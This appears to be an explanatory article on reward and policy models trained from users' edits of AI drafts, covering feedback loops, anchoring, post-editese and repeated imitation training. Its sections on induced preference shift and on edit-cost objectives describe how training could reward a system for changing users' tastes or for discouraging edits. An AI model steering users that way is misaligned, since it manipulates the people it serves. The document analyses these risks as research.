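# Feedback loops when reward models learn from edits the system itself induced

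## How user edits become a training signal

Many writing and coding assistants use a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, to draft an email, a summary or a block of code. The user then changes whatever is unsatisfactory before using it. The provider can log each draft with its corrected version and train the next model on the pairs. This feedback costs the provider little because people edit to get a result they need, whereas the usual alternative is to pay annotators to compare outputs. But users are reacting to the assistant's own draft, and part of that draft survives in their final version. The next model learns from the surviving text, and its drafts prompt the next round of edits. This feedback loop may correct the assistant's habits or entrench them.

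Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) formalize the setting in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. The context x is all the information available to the assistant, including the request, the surrounding document and perhaps the user's calendar. The assistant produces a draft y, and the user edits it into y′. If the user changes nothing, the edit is empty and y′ = y. They model the user as an unknown probability distribution q(y′ | x, y), which gives the probability of each possible final version given the context and the draft. Because q depends on y, the theory allows for the draft's influence on the edit. The edit cost c = Δ(y, y′) measures how much the user changed. It is usually the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that turns one text into the other.

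### Policies and reward models

The tools come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn raw language models into chat assistants. The policy π(y | x) is the model, which gives each context x a distribution over drafts y. A second model, the reward model, scores outputs, and developers train the policy to earn high scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind InstructGPT, applied this method with a reward model fitted to human comparisons of answers.

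To get from comparisons to scores, developers normally use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of a text, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring option about an 88% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices most probable.

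A reward model is a stand-in for what people want, and a policy trained too hard against it drifts into text that scores well for bad reasons. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. In the textbook form that Lambert (2025) gives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

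KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, the old model π₀. If the policy minimizes expected edit cost c(x, y) instead of maximizing reward, the best policy under this penalty is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(−c(x, y)/β). Because π₀ is a factor in this product, a style that the old model hardly ever produces stays rare unless it saves the user a great deal of editing.

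### Three uses of one logged edit

Misra and colleagues point out that a single record (x, y, y′) contains three kinds of feedback that researchers usually study apart. The simplest use is to imitate the edit. The developer takes y′ as a sample of good behaviour and picks the policy that maximises

(1/n) Σᵢ log π(yᵢ′ | xᵢ).

This is supervised fine-tuning, and the draft y does not appear in the formula. Its weakness is that people often stop editing when the text is good enough, so y′ may still be far from what they would like best.

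A developer who distrusts y′ as a target can still assume that it beats y. The pair then becomes a preference judgement. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish* (2025) takes this route to an explicit reward model, fitting scores for writing quality to the preferences implied by experts' edits. Misra and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and maximises

(1/n) Σᵢ log σ( β log [π(yᵢ′ | xᵢ)/π₀(yᵢ′ | xᵢ)] − β log [π(yᵢ | xᵢ)/π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ)] ).

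This is again the Bradley–Terry model, with β log(π/π₀) as the score. Training makes the edit more likely and the draft less likely, relative to the reference policy. In ordinary RLHF data, annotators typically compare two texts sampled independently from the model, but here one text is a reworking of the other. Misra and colleagues recover the Bradley–Terry form only by assuming a particular balance between the chance of editing y into y′ and the chance of editing y′ into y.

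The remaining use ignores the wording of y′ and keeps only the amount of work. The developer fits a cost model f to the logged costs by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ, yᵢ) − cᵢ)²,

and then trains the policy to minimise

E[ f̄(x, y) + β log (π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) ].

The bar marks a pessimistic version of f. For each draft, it takes the highest prediction from all the cost models that fit the logs about equally well, so that the policy gains nothing from drafts that the logs don't cover. A cost model like this is a reward model with the sign reversed.

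The theory in the same paper predicts where each use should fail. Imitation has an error that no amount of data removes. The bound on this error grows with the distance between the reference policy and the best policy, and shrinks as users become more likely to jump straight to the best text. DPO avoids this error but needs logs that cover the relevant alternatives. Learning from cost works well when the cost function is simple and the logged drafts already include good ones.

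### Results with simulated users

The test tasks come from an earlier paper, *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the PRELUDE framework and the CIPHER algorithm. CIPHER leaves the model's weights unchanged and has the model describe the user's preference in words. After each substantial edit, it prompts the model to explain why the user changed y into y′, and stores the answer ("bullet points, brief", say) with the context. For a new request, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past contexts, merges them and adds the result to the prompt. Users can read and correct the descriptions. Over 200 rounds with GPT-4 simulating the user, CIPHER cut total edit distance by 31% on summaries and 73% on emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing.

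Misra and colleagues reused the two tasks but trained the weights. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and Qwen 3 32B played the user, working from a hidden list of preferences such as "structured, straight to the points, respectful". A "strong" user edited towards every preference on the list, and a "weak" user towards only a few each time. The researchers logged 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails with each type of user, then tested every policy on 200 new requests, always with the strong user. The table gives the mean edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. The column headings show which user produced the training edits, and the last column gives the largest gap to the best method in any setting.

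| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Imitate the edit | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Prefer edit to draft (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.161 |
| Choose at deployment | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.159 |

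The last method keeps all the trained policies and picks one for each request. It uses a bandit algorithm, a standard way of choosing among options whose payoffs are unknown. At request t it selects the policy with the lowest value of

C(π)/N(π) − α √(log t / N(π)),

where N(π) counts how often the policy has had a turn and C(π) is the total edit cost it has run up. The subtracted term favours policies with few trials, so each gets a hearing before the algorithm settles.

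Imitation behaved as the theory predicts. It nearly halved the editing of summaries when the training edits came from strong users, but barely reduced it when they came from weak ones. DPO on strong users' summaries did worse than no training. The DPO policies, like those trained on both losses, also tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of tokens, so the researchers had to trim the output. Choosing at deployment was best in none of the four settings, but its worst gap was the smallest of any method. That gap was 0.159, against 0.161 for training on both losses, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. With a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, as the test user, the gaps were 0.086 and 0.096, again too close to separate. The results therefore give good support for combining signals, but little reason to prefer choosing at deployment over training on both losses. They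 can't be used to compare edit cost as a training signal, because the researchers left that method out as too hard to implement.

All the editors in that study were language models, and people might not give the same answer. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified PRELUDE task with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 people. With simulated users, two ways of learning from past edits beat the baseline after a single example. With people, putting past edits into the prompt brought no significant improvement between the first and last summary. Inferring a list of preferences did bring a significant improvement, but that group had only eight people, who seemed mostly to be deleting sentences. The study was small, excluded many participants, and used cruder algorithms than CIPHER. Still, GPT-4o's edits were longer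 and more consistent than people's, which makes a simulated user's preferences easier to learn.

### The loop

Deployment joins these pieces into a cycle:

1. The current policy produces a draft.
2. The user edits it.
3. The developer trains on the logged pair, by any of the methods above.
4. The new policy produces the next draft, and the user edits that.

In an example with invented numbers, a writer's unassisted emails score 0 on a formality scale. The assistant writes a draft at m = 10, and the writer tones it down to 5 instead of starting again. The sent email keeps half the difference between the draft and what the writer would have written alone. This fraction is the pull of the draft, a, so here a = 0.5. An edit is draft-shaped if the resulting text is closer to the draft than what the user would have written alone.

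In the illustration, imitation sets the next draft's target at 5. The preference pair ranks 5 above 10, which gives a direction but no stopping point, because it doesn't compare 5 with 0. The record of editing effort shows that a draft at 10 took 5 units of editing. A model of editing effort could learn that a draft at 0 needs no editing, but only if the logs also contained drafts at levels other than 10.

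Edited text resembles the draft it started from, even when the user's taste has not changed. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a simulated user who wanted text for young children. The assistant had wrongly inferred that the user liked a question-and-answer format, and it summarised an article on hot dogs that way. The user simplified the words but kept all four questions. Writing without a draft, the same user produced two plain paragraphs. Similarly, someone can send emails shaped by an assistant's drafts for years and return to their own style the day the assistant is switched off.

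An induced preference shift is a change in what the user wants that the system's outputs caused. For example, after a year of formal drafts, the writer might compose at 2 unaided and like it better. Edit logs alone may not reveal such a shift. Suppose the drafts stay at 10 and the edited versions rise from 5 to 6. The writer's preferred formality may have risen to 2 with the pull still at 0.5, or the writer may still prefer 0 but have grown lazier about editing, raising the pull to 0.6. Both explanations give exactly 6.

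Training rewards moving users only if their preferences can move and the objective credits a draft with later savings in editing. In Misra and colleagues' model, the stated goal is to minimise total edit cost over many requests, but training cannot credit a draft with later savings because q never changes and each context arrives independently of earlier drafts. Standard RLHF is also single-step because, as Lambert notes, the model's answer does not determine the next prompt. Preferences could still drift under such training, but the training would not have rewarded the drift. It can reward the drift if q depends on past drafts and the objective is the total edit cost. For example, once the email writer has moved from 0 to 2, with the pull still at 0.5, each draft at 10 needs 4 units of editing instead of 5, so the total falls even though the drafts are the same.

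## Why an edited draft differs from what the user would have written alone

A short formula covers any edit that moves text along a single scale. Let s be the text the user would have written alone, m the draft and a the pull of the draft. Then

edit = a·m + (1 − a)·s.

In the email illustration, the draft is m = 10, the user's unassisted text is s = 0 and the pull toward the draft is a = 0.5, so the edit is 5. The draft has no effect on the edit at a = 0, influences it at any higher value, and is left unchanged at a = 1. The pull is a = (edit − s)/(m − s), so calculating it requires all three texts. A log holds only the draft and the edit, so experimenters who want to know the pull usually have to collect unassisted writing as well.

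The formula treats a text as one number, but real texts have many features, and the draft's pull can differ from one feature to another. A user might restore their own spelling everywhere (a = 0) and keep the draft's paragraph order (a = 1). The text a user would write alone also isn't always the one they would like best. The illustration sets both to 0, but someone writing in a second language may prefer a polished draft to anything they could write unaided.

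### Five reasons to stop halfway

The writer in the illustration could stop at 5 for at least five reasons, and the log would show 10 followed by 5 in every case. To see how the reasons differ, suppose a colleague later gives the writer a finished version of the same email at 0, so that choosing it takes no work.

| Cause | Why the writer stops at 5 | Choice between 5 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Next to a draft at 10, an email at 5 already feels relaxed | 0, once the draft has faded from mind |
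| Saving effort | The email is still too stiff, but fixing it would take too long | 0 |
| Not noticing | Some stiff phrases escape the writer's eye | 0, once someone points them out |
| Good enough | The remaining difference doesn't matter to the writer | Either |
| Persuasion | The writer now thinks a fairly formal email works better | 5 |

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to drift towards a value the person has just seen, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. When an edit results from anchoring, saving effort or not noticing, it is a poor guide to the user's preference, because the user would choose the version they would have written alone if it were offered. When the writer stops editing because the draft is good enough, the edit shows that the draft is acceptable, but not that the writer prefers it to what they would have written alone. Only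 a writer persuaded by the draft prefers the edited version. That preference may be a considered judgement about one email, or part of a lasting change of the kind that experiments on attitude change look for.

Whatever the cause, the writer did prefer a formality level of 5 over 10. The problem is that training a model to imitate the edited draft treats the remaining formality as something the writer chose. Preference pairs have less of this problem, because a feature that the user left alone appears in both texts and gives the model little evidence either way.

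### Correcting a parser's labels

The cleanest early measurement of a draft's influence on its editor comes from grammatical annotation, where written guidelines settle most answers and personal taste matters little. To build training and test data, linguists label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, the word it depends on (its head) and the name of that relation. They often save time by correcting labels produced by a program called a parser.

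*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested this practice on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. Five students with months of annotation experience were randomly assigned roles for each sentence. One student labelled the sentence from scratch and another corrected those labels. Two more each corrected the output of a different parser, Turbo or RBG. Nobody correcting labels knew whether a person or a program had produced them. This gave three "gold standards", or answer keys, for the same sentences. The table shows the percentage of words for which each parser's original output matched each key on both the head and the relation.

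| Answer key | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, corrected | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo's output, corrected | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG's output, corrected | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The two parsers, Turbo and RBG, scored the same against the human key. Turbo led by 4.3 points on the key that began as its own output, and RBG led by 3.5 points on the key that began as RBG's. A difference in quality between the parsers can't explain this, because the leader depended on which parser produced the draft. Each parser also scored higher against the other's corrected output than against the human key, by about 2.5 points on average. The two parsers make some of the same choices, and the students tended to leave those unchanged.

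These scores also give a rough value for the pull. Turbo's output differed from the human key on 17.7% of words, but from its own corrected version on only 10.8%. About 39% of the original distance therefore remained after correction, so a ≈ 0.39. The same calculation for RBG gives 0.32. The annotators were trained, and the form required them to delete a mark on every line they approved, to keep them from approving labels without checking them.

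To check whether the surviving labels were good anyway, each sentence's fifth student ranked the competing labels without knowing where they came from. When the keys gave a word different heads, these judges preferred the human key to corrected Turbo 64% of the time and to corrected RBG 61% of the time. The preference rose to 78–79% where a student had approved a choice that only one of the parsers had made. Where both parsers had made the same choice, it fell to 58%, and for relation names to 52%, which is close to chance. So some of the surviving labels were plain mistakes, and others were about as good as the human ones. Berzak and colleagues attribute the effect to anchoring. Their design shows that parser output pulls the final labels toward it, but can't show why, since a student who overlooked a wrong label would produce the same result.

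Suggestions from language models have a similar effect on more open-ended tasks. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 people to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes, and took the majority view of five annotators per excerpt. In the main experiment, on health and vaccination, majorities chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested tags when annotators couldn't see the suggestions, and 81–87% when they could. The number of excerpts tagged with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. *The LLM Effect* (2024) found that expert annotators' agreement with a model also rose, from 43.9% to 71.5%, once they saw its suggestions.

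The shift also distorts evaluation. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's tags with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and surplus tags. The same tags averaged 0.47 against the unaided answers and 0.79 against the assisted ones. A developer who tests an assistant against edits of its own drafts should expect similarly inflated scores.

### Editing for personal style

Writing assistants mostly deal with matters that no guideline settles, so Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, chose tasks in which people care about sounding like themselves, such as wedding vows, eulogies and apologies. Each of the 100 people they recruited online picked six of eight tasks. Participants wrote two of the texts alone. For the other four, they listed the details to include, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the list into a draft of about 150 words, and they spent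 at least two minutes editing it to reflect their own style. The researchers excluded anyone who did not finish or edited none of the drafts, which left 81 people. Excluding people who kept every draft unchanged probably makes the drafts' influence on the final texts look weaker than it would be among all users.

The researchers measured style with LUAR, a neural network trained to give similar numerical codes to texts by the same author. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their codes, which is at most 1. To check the network, they had it pick the author of an unassisted text from 81 candidates. It ranked the right person first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance.

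Editing moved the drafts part of the way towards the writer's unassisted style (g = 0.55) and away from the style of model-written text (g = −0.41). Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and by convention 0.5 is a medium effect. The texts moved further towards their own editor's style than towards other participants', so people were not just making the drafts sound generally human.

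Even so, the edited texts remained much closer to model text than to their editors' unassisted writing (g = −1.43). The shift was modest in the raw scores in Baumler and colleagues' appendix. On tasks where participants gave style the highest importance, average similarity to their own writing rose from 0.51 to 0.56, while similarity to model text fell from 0.73 to 0.69. A second style model gave the same pattern. Although people made individual changes, they left largely the same traits in place, and an edited text resembled other people's edited texts more than its editor's unassisted writing (g = 1.14).

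For example, one participant editing a draft of their wedding vows replaced "My love" with "My soon to be husband" and made a few other substitutions, changing about 9% of the words. They kept the road trips at dawn, the cozy nights on the couch and the rhythm of the sentences. By LUAR's measure, the edited vows were very slightly less like the participant's own writing than the draft was.

Participants did not perceive the gap, and rated the edited texts about as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone (g = 0.01). Their ratings of the treatment texts correlated only weakly with the measured similarity (r = 0.24). When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 chose to edit a model's draft, 20 chose to write alone, and 3 chose to use the draft unedited.

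Baumler and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Writers may know a few famous signs of machine prose, such as em dashes and the word "delve", and miss others they might have wanted to change. Or LUAR may register features that writers don't regard as part of their style, in which case the draft was good enough and they lost nothing they cared about. The study can't show which explanation is correct.

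It also does not yield a value for a. Two unassisted texts by one person are never identical in style, whereas o4-mini's texts closely resemble one another, so some of the gap of 1.43 would probably remain even if the draft had no influence. The record of each person's own style was also limited to two short texts, written for different tasks from the ones they edited. Since the details were invented, nobody had to send the apology, and people might edit more heavily for a real recipient.

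### Post-edited machine translation

Professional translators were correcting machine drafts long before chatbots arrived, and researchers call the traits of the resulting prose post-editese. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, used three datasets to compare translations that people wrote from scratch, raw machine output, and machine output that people had corrected. In all six comparisons, the translations from scratch had the most varied vocabulary, measured as the number of different words divided by the total, the raw output had the least varied, and the corrected text fell in between. The corrected text also fell in between in five of the six comparisons of how closely the sequence of word classes (noun, verb and so on) followed patterns typical of the source language.

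Toral doesn't calculate a pull, but the reported figures are enough for a rough estimate. For German into English, raw output had 2.94% less variety in vocabulary than translation from scratch, and corrected output had 2.05% less, so a = 2.05/2.94 ≈ 0.70. The same calculation for English into French gives 0.19. One dataset is excluded because its raw and corrected texts came from different translation systems. Across the other five comparisons, the pull ranges from 0.19 to 0.70 on vocabulary and from 0.18 to 0.41 on word order.

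The formula fails on another measure, the share of words that carry content. In three of six comparisons, the corrected text was further from human translation than the raw output was, which would put *a* above 1 and evidently means that editing can introduce new patterns.

Several things besides the draft could have produced these differences. In two of the datasets, the translators stopped editing early because they had instructions to edit lightly, and in one of these to make only the changes needed for acceptable quality. In one dataset, professionals corrected the drafts while the translators working from scratch may have been amateurs. In another, the translators working from scratch had started from a different language. Daems and colleagues, in an earlier study that Toral discusses, found no post-editese in news translated from English into Dutch. Neither translation students nor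 an automatic classifier could pick out the corrected texts. A difference that shows up in averages over hundreds of sentences may not be noticeable in a single sentence.

Text edited from a draft is not necessarily worse than text written from scratch. In the earlier studies that Toral reviews, readers of a software manual preferred translation from scratch by 63% to 37%, while judges of Wikipedia articles ranked corrected machine translations higher.

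### How much each cause contributes

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman et al., 2025) comes closest to separating the causes. In the study, 2,784 people checked carbon emission figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports, though the researchers had written the figures and planted the errors. Half had to type in the correct number whenever they rejected a figure, and this extra work led them to reject fewer. But accuracy differed little, at 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, because people who had to type also rejected fewer correct figures.

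The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. In this task, then, errors survived much more because participants failed to recognise them than because they were reluctant to fix them. Unfamiliar habits of style are probably hard to spot too, more like broken reporting rules than wrong digits. Beck and colleagues also found that people who viewed AI favourably let more errors through, so the draft's influence is likely to vary from user to user.

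Other evidence suggests that saving effort is only part of the explanation. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions took no less time than those who worked unaided, although they also had to answer an extra question about each excerpt. But in an exploratory analysis, Baumler and colleagues found that editing removed only about half as much of the model's style on tasks where participants gave personal style less than top importance, as we would expect if people edit until the result is good enough for the occasion. None of these experiments isolates anchoring.

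The form of a draft also affects how much of it users keep. In *Ai.llude*, Zhou and Sterman (2024) gave 27 creative writers an editor with two commands for continuing their stories. One produced a fluent continuation. The other produced four unrelated fragments, such as a plot turn and a detail of the setting, that had to be rewritten to be usable. Writers kept 60% of the words in the fluent continuations and 16% of those in the fragments. These percentages don't measure the draft's pull directly, since writers might have chosen some of the same words anyway. But the same people used both commands, so the pull can't be a fixed trait of the user. If fluency discourages rewriting, an assistant whose drafts become more fluent may exert a stronger pull on users whose tastes have not changed.

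### Whether accepting a draft endorses it

A developer might reply that these differences don't matter, because the user was free to change anything and sent the result under their own name. Translation researchers often reason similarly, treating unedited text as acceptable. *DivEMT* (2022), a study of translators correcting machine output in six languages, labels the sentences they left unchanged "error-less". *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) reports that raters edited only 37 of 150 machine-translated German–English segments, and assumes they found the rest good enough.

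When a user leaves a draft unedited, it is easier to defend the conclusion that the draft was good enough than that it had no errors. Suppose that users see every fault and fix it whenever the improvement justifies the effort. If they change nothing, then no available change was worth the effort, which limits how far the draft can fall short of what they want. A ten-page report, where changing the tone might take an hour, can fall further short than a one-line reply. The user might still have preferred their own version to the draft if neither had taken any effort.

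Even this limit disappears when users miss faults, as they often do. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment accepted 69% of the errors that involved the reporting rules, and they are very unlikely to have endorsed figures that broke the rules they were trying to apply. Berzak and colleagues' students approved some choices that their peers, judging blind, rejected almost four times out of five.

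Interviews suggest that people may accept suggested text without fully endorsing it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports on 19 people who wrote about social media with an assistant that the researchers had set up to push one side of the argument, then watched a replay of the session and explained their choices. Most accepted a suggestion because they broadly agreed with it, and for some it was enough that the sentence didn't contradict them. Others admired the prose, wanted to save effort or treated the suggestion as a default. Several accepted sentences that they said they wouldn't have written, and two described coming to accept suggestions without reading to the end, so they couldn't have endorsed everything they accepted. Participants still felt in control because they could delete the text later. These were short suggestions that appeared while people typed, so people may read complete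 drafts more closely.

The objection is strongest for Baumler and colleagues' participants, who read the drafts, worked on them and judged the results to be in their own style. It is hard to justify overruling them with an outside standard of what they sound like. Their edits are good evidence of what text they are content to send, but weaker evidence of what they would choose, because they rated each text separately and never compared an edited apology with one they had written themselves on the same subject. The features they left in place were also much the same across participants, although their unassisted writing varied widely. A developer who read those features as the separate preferences of 81 people would be mistaking o4-mini's style for theirs.

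## What repeated training does when the user's preferences stay fixed

Suppose the writer in the email illustration has fixed tastes and always writes at formality 0 when working without a draft. The assistant's first drafts are at formality 10. The pull of the draft is now a = 0.8, so each edit closes only a fifth of the gap between the draft and what the writer wants. After every round, the developer trains the next model to imitate the latest edits, and that model writes its drafts at the same formality as those edits.

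The first edit lands at 8, so the next draft starts there, and the one after that starts at 6.4. After t rounds of training the draft is at

mₜ = s + aᵗ(m₀ − s) = 10 × 0.8ᵗ,

which comes to 1.07 after ten rounds. Every edit along the way is draft-shaped, yet the drafts keep moving towards 0. Pull alone slows the learning without stopping it. Bringing the drafts within 1 of the writer's own style takes 4 rounds at a = 0.5, 11 rounds at 0.8 and 45 rounds at 0.95.

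The drafts stop changing if the writer ignores any gap of 3 or less. They follow the same path as before for six rounds and reach 2.62. The writer sends that draft unchanged, so the next model also learns to draft at 2.62. The model is now performatively stable, meaning that it is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. The writer would still choose 0 when working alone, but the log now contains no edits, so the writer appears perfectly satisfied.

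The writer might instead leave some drafts unedited at random, perhaps on busy days. If one draft in ten gets an edit, nine of the ten texts in the log stay at 10 and the other is at 8, so the average target is 9.8. The table shows how the average draft changes under several editing habits, with a pull of 0.8 whenever the writer edits.

| Habit | Start | 1 round | 3 rounds | 6 rounds | 10 rounds |
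|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits every draft | 10 | 8 | 5.12 | 2.62 | 1.07 |
| Ignores gaps of 3 or less | 10 | 8 | 5.12 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Edits half the drafts | 10 | 9 | 7.29 | 5.31 | 3.49 |
| Edits one draft in ten | 10 | 9.8 | 9.41 | 8.86 | 8.17 |
| Edits every draft, but the developer trains on all past edits | 10 | 8 | 6.72 | 5.92 | 5.38 |

In the last row, the developer keeps old logs, so the early edits, which started from very formal drafts, stay in the average. The drafts still approach 0 in theory, but they would need more than 40,000 rounds to get below 1.

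### Imitating the edits, round after round

Misra and colleagues prove that repeated imitation can work for whole distributions of text too. Their theorem assumes that the user has at least probability γ of turning any draft directly into the best text. Under this assumption and a condition on how users edit, explained below, one round of editing multiplies the distance between the model's drafts and the best policy by at most 1 − γ. Distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of texts. Each round must also collect more edits than the last, so that sampling error shrinks along with the distance. At γ = 0.2, the number of edits grows by a factor of at least 1/0.8² ≈ 1.56 per round, or about 87 over ten rounds.

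The writer who ignores small gaps never turns a draft at 2.62 into one at 0, so γ = 0 for this writer and the theorem does not guarantee any progress. Another limitation is that the theory's definition of "best" depends on edit cost. If a writer leaves everything within 3 alone, drafts at 0 and at 2.62 both have zero edit cost, and the theory gives no reason to prefer 0. Convergence to the best policy therefore means convergence to drafts that people rarely edit, which is good only if people edit what they dislike.

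Imitation has nonetheless done well in a commercial product. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion tool at Tencent Cloud that learns from what programmers leave in the file. When the tool makes a suggestion, it records the code before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves elsewhere or changes that surrounding code, the tool takes the code now between the two parts as the training target. A second language model trims the target to a single step. Programmers accepted 25.7% of suggestions before the model was trained this way and 35.7% afterward, and the model also did well with users outside the company.

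That is good evidence that a loop of this kind can correct a model, at least for a while. Faulty code often fails when someone runs it, so programmers have a reason to fix faults that a writer might leave in. Dong and colleagues call the final code "irrefutable ground truth", but the acceptance rate is not a test of that claim, because it would also rise if suggestions became easier to accept without careful checking. The researchers trimmed the targets so that a user could check each suggestion in seconds, which may account for part of the gain.

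Imitating edited medical notes can go wrong even when every edit is an improvement. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (*Actionable Feedback*, 2026) examined notes from 30,000 patient encounters that an AI scribe drafted and clinicians edited. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one clinical change that the model's input does not support. For example, a doctor may add a recent test result that nobody mentioned in the recorded conversation. Because the result isn't in the model's input, a model trained to imitate the edited note may learn only that such notes contain test results, and invent one.

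To test this, Jeong and colleagues built a dataset from 5,821 public hospital records. Three small open models drafted summaries of each hospital stay, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts towards the summary a clinician had written. Fine-tuning on the edits brought new drafts closer to clinicians' summaries by several measures, but also added unsupported content. The researchers then tried undoing the edits that were unsupported or seemed to reflect one clinician's personal style before training. The models kept much of the improvement and largely avoided adding unsupported content.

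The remedy has a drawback in the feedback loop that the experiment did not examine. Undoing an edit restores the draft's version, so the filtered target is closer to the draft than the clinician's own text was. Restoring the draft's version is clearly right when the edit concerns a test result the model couldn't have known. But when the edit concerns style, the target keeps the model's style even where a clinician changed it.

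### Why preference pairs tolerate reluctance

A preference pair records only that the edit beats the draft, so the developer needs the pairs to point the right way. Misra and colleagues guarantee this with what they call the balance equation. Leaving out the context x, it says that

q(y′ | y) / q(y | y′) = π\*(y′) / π\*(y),

where q gives the chance that a user edits one text into another and π\* is the best policy. If π\* makes an email at 5 four times as likely as one at 10, users must turn a 10 into a 5 four times as readily as they turn a 5 into a 10.

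Two texts can end up as a pair in the log in two ways. Either the old model π₀ drafts y and the user turns it into y′, or the model drafts y′ and the user turns it into y. The share of these pairs in which y′ is the edited version is

π₀(y) q(y′ | y) / [π₀(y) q(y′ | y) + π₀(y′) q(y | y′)].

The balance equation lets us replace q(y′ | y) with π\*(y′) and q(y | y′) with π\*(y), since only their ratio matters. The best policy is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(−c(y)/β), where c is the expected edit cost, so both terms in the denominator now contain π₀(y)π₀(y′). These factors cancel and leave

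σ((c(y) − c(y′)) / β).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, where a lower cost means a higher score. The probability no longer depends on how often the old model wrote each text, so a phrase gains no advantage in these comparisons just because the old model used it constantly.

If the user edits only a fraction e of drafts, regardless of their content, both q(y′ | y) and q(y | y′) shrink by the factor e, which cancels from their ratio. The pairs keep their direction and odds, but the log contains fewer of them. Costs also shrink by e, but a smaller β makes up for that. Unedited drafts have no effect on DPO training, because the two terms inside the DPO formula cancel when y′ = y. In imitation, however, an unedited draft is itself the target, which is why the writer who edits one email in ten leaves the drafts at 8.17 after ten rounds.

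Users may be more reluctant to edit some drafts than others. Write e(y) for the chance that a user touches draft y at all, and keep c for the cost without any reluctance. The log-odds in favour of y′ become

(c(y) − c(y′)) / β + log(e(y) / e(y′)).

The second term rewards a draft for discouraging edits. Suppose y′ scores 1 higher than y on this scale, so it should win 73% of comparisons. If y is so polished that users edit it only 10% of the time, while they edit y′ 50% of the time, the second term is log 0.2 ≈ −1.6. Then y′ would win only 35% of comparisons, and training would favour y, the worse text.

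A reversal like this requires users who sometimes edit good text into worse, which the email writer never does. Uneven reluctance to edit reduces the number of pairs in that log, but every pair still points towards 0. The writer who ignores gaps of 3 or less produces no new pairs once drafts reach 2.62, but the old ones are still informative. If the developer assumes that this writer has one ideal level and dislikes departures equally in either direction, then preferring 2.62 to the previous draft at 3.28 puts the ideal below the midpoint, 2.95. Drafts that were too casual would supply a lower limit in the same way. Imitating the final edits would leave the model at 2.62 regardless.

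### How edit cost misranks drafts

Training on the amount of editing can favour the wrong draft even when users' edits never make a draft worse. Take two drafts from the email illustration, and suppose that whenever the writer edits, the result is 0. One draft is at 10, but it is fluent and complete, so the writer edits it only one time in ten. The average amount of editing is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The other draft is at 4 but is visibly unfinished in places, so the writer edits it half the time, and the average is 0.5 × 4 = 2.

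A cost model with plenty of data learns these averages correctly. If the old model wrote the two drafts equally often, training the policy on this cost model with β = 1 makes the draft at 10 about e^(2−1) ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the draft at 4. More data won't help, because the estimates are already right. The pessimistic version of the cost model won't help either, because it only guards against drafts that the logs don't cover, and these logs cover both.

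Equal reluctance to edit would be harmless here, as it is for preference pairs, because it scales every edit cost by the same factor. Problems arise when reluctance differs between drafts. Differences in pull have the same effect even if the writer edits every time. For example, a gap of 10 at a = 0.9 gives an edit cost of 1, while a gap of 4 at a = 0.5 gives an edit cost of 2. Such differences are realistic. The writers in Zhou and Sterman's study kept much more of the fluent continuations than of the fragments, so a system that counted changes would have scored fluency highly whatever the writers thought of the story.

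### When a model learns from its own output

When a user leaves a draft unedited, the model's own text enters its training data. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied how training on a model's own outputs affects its biases over many rounds. Their motivating example is an image tagger trained on photos from the internet. Some people tag their new photos by hand, others let the model do it, and the next version trains on both.

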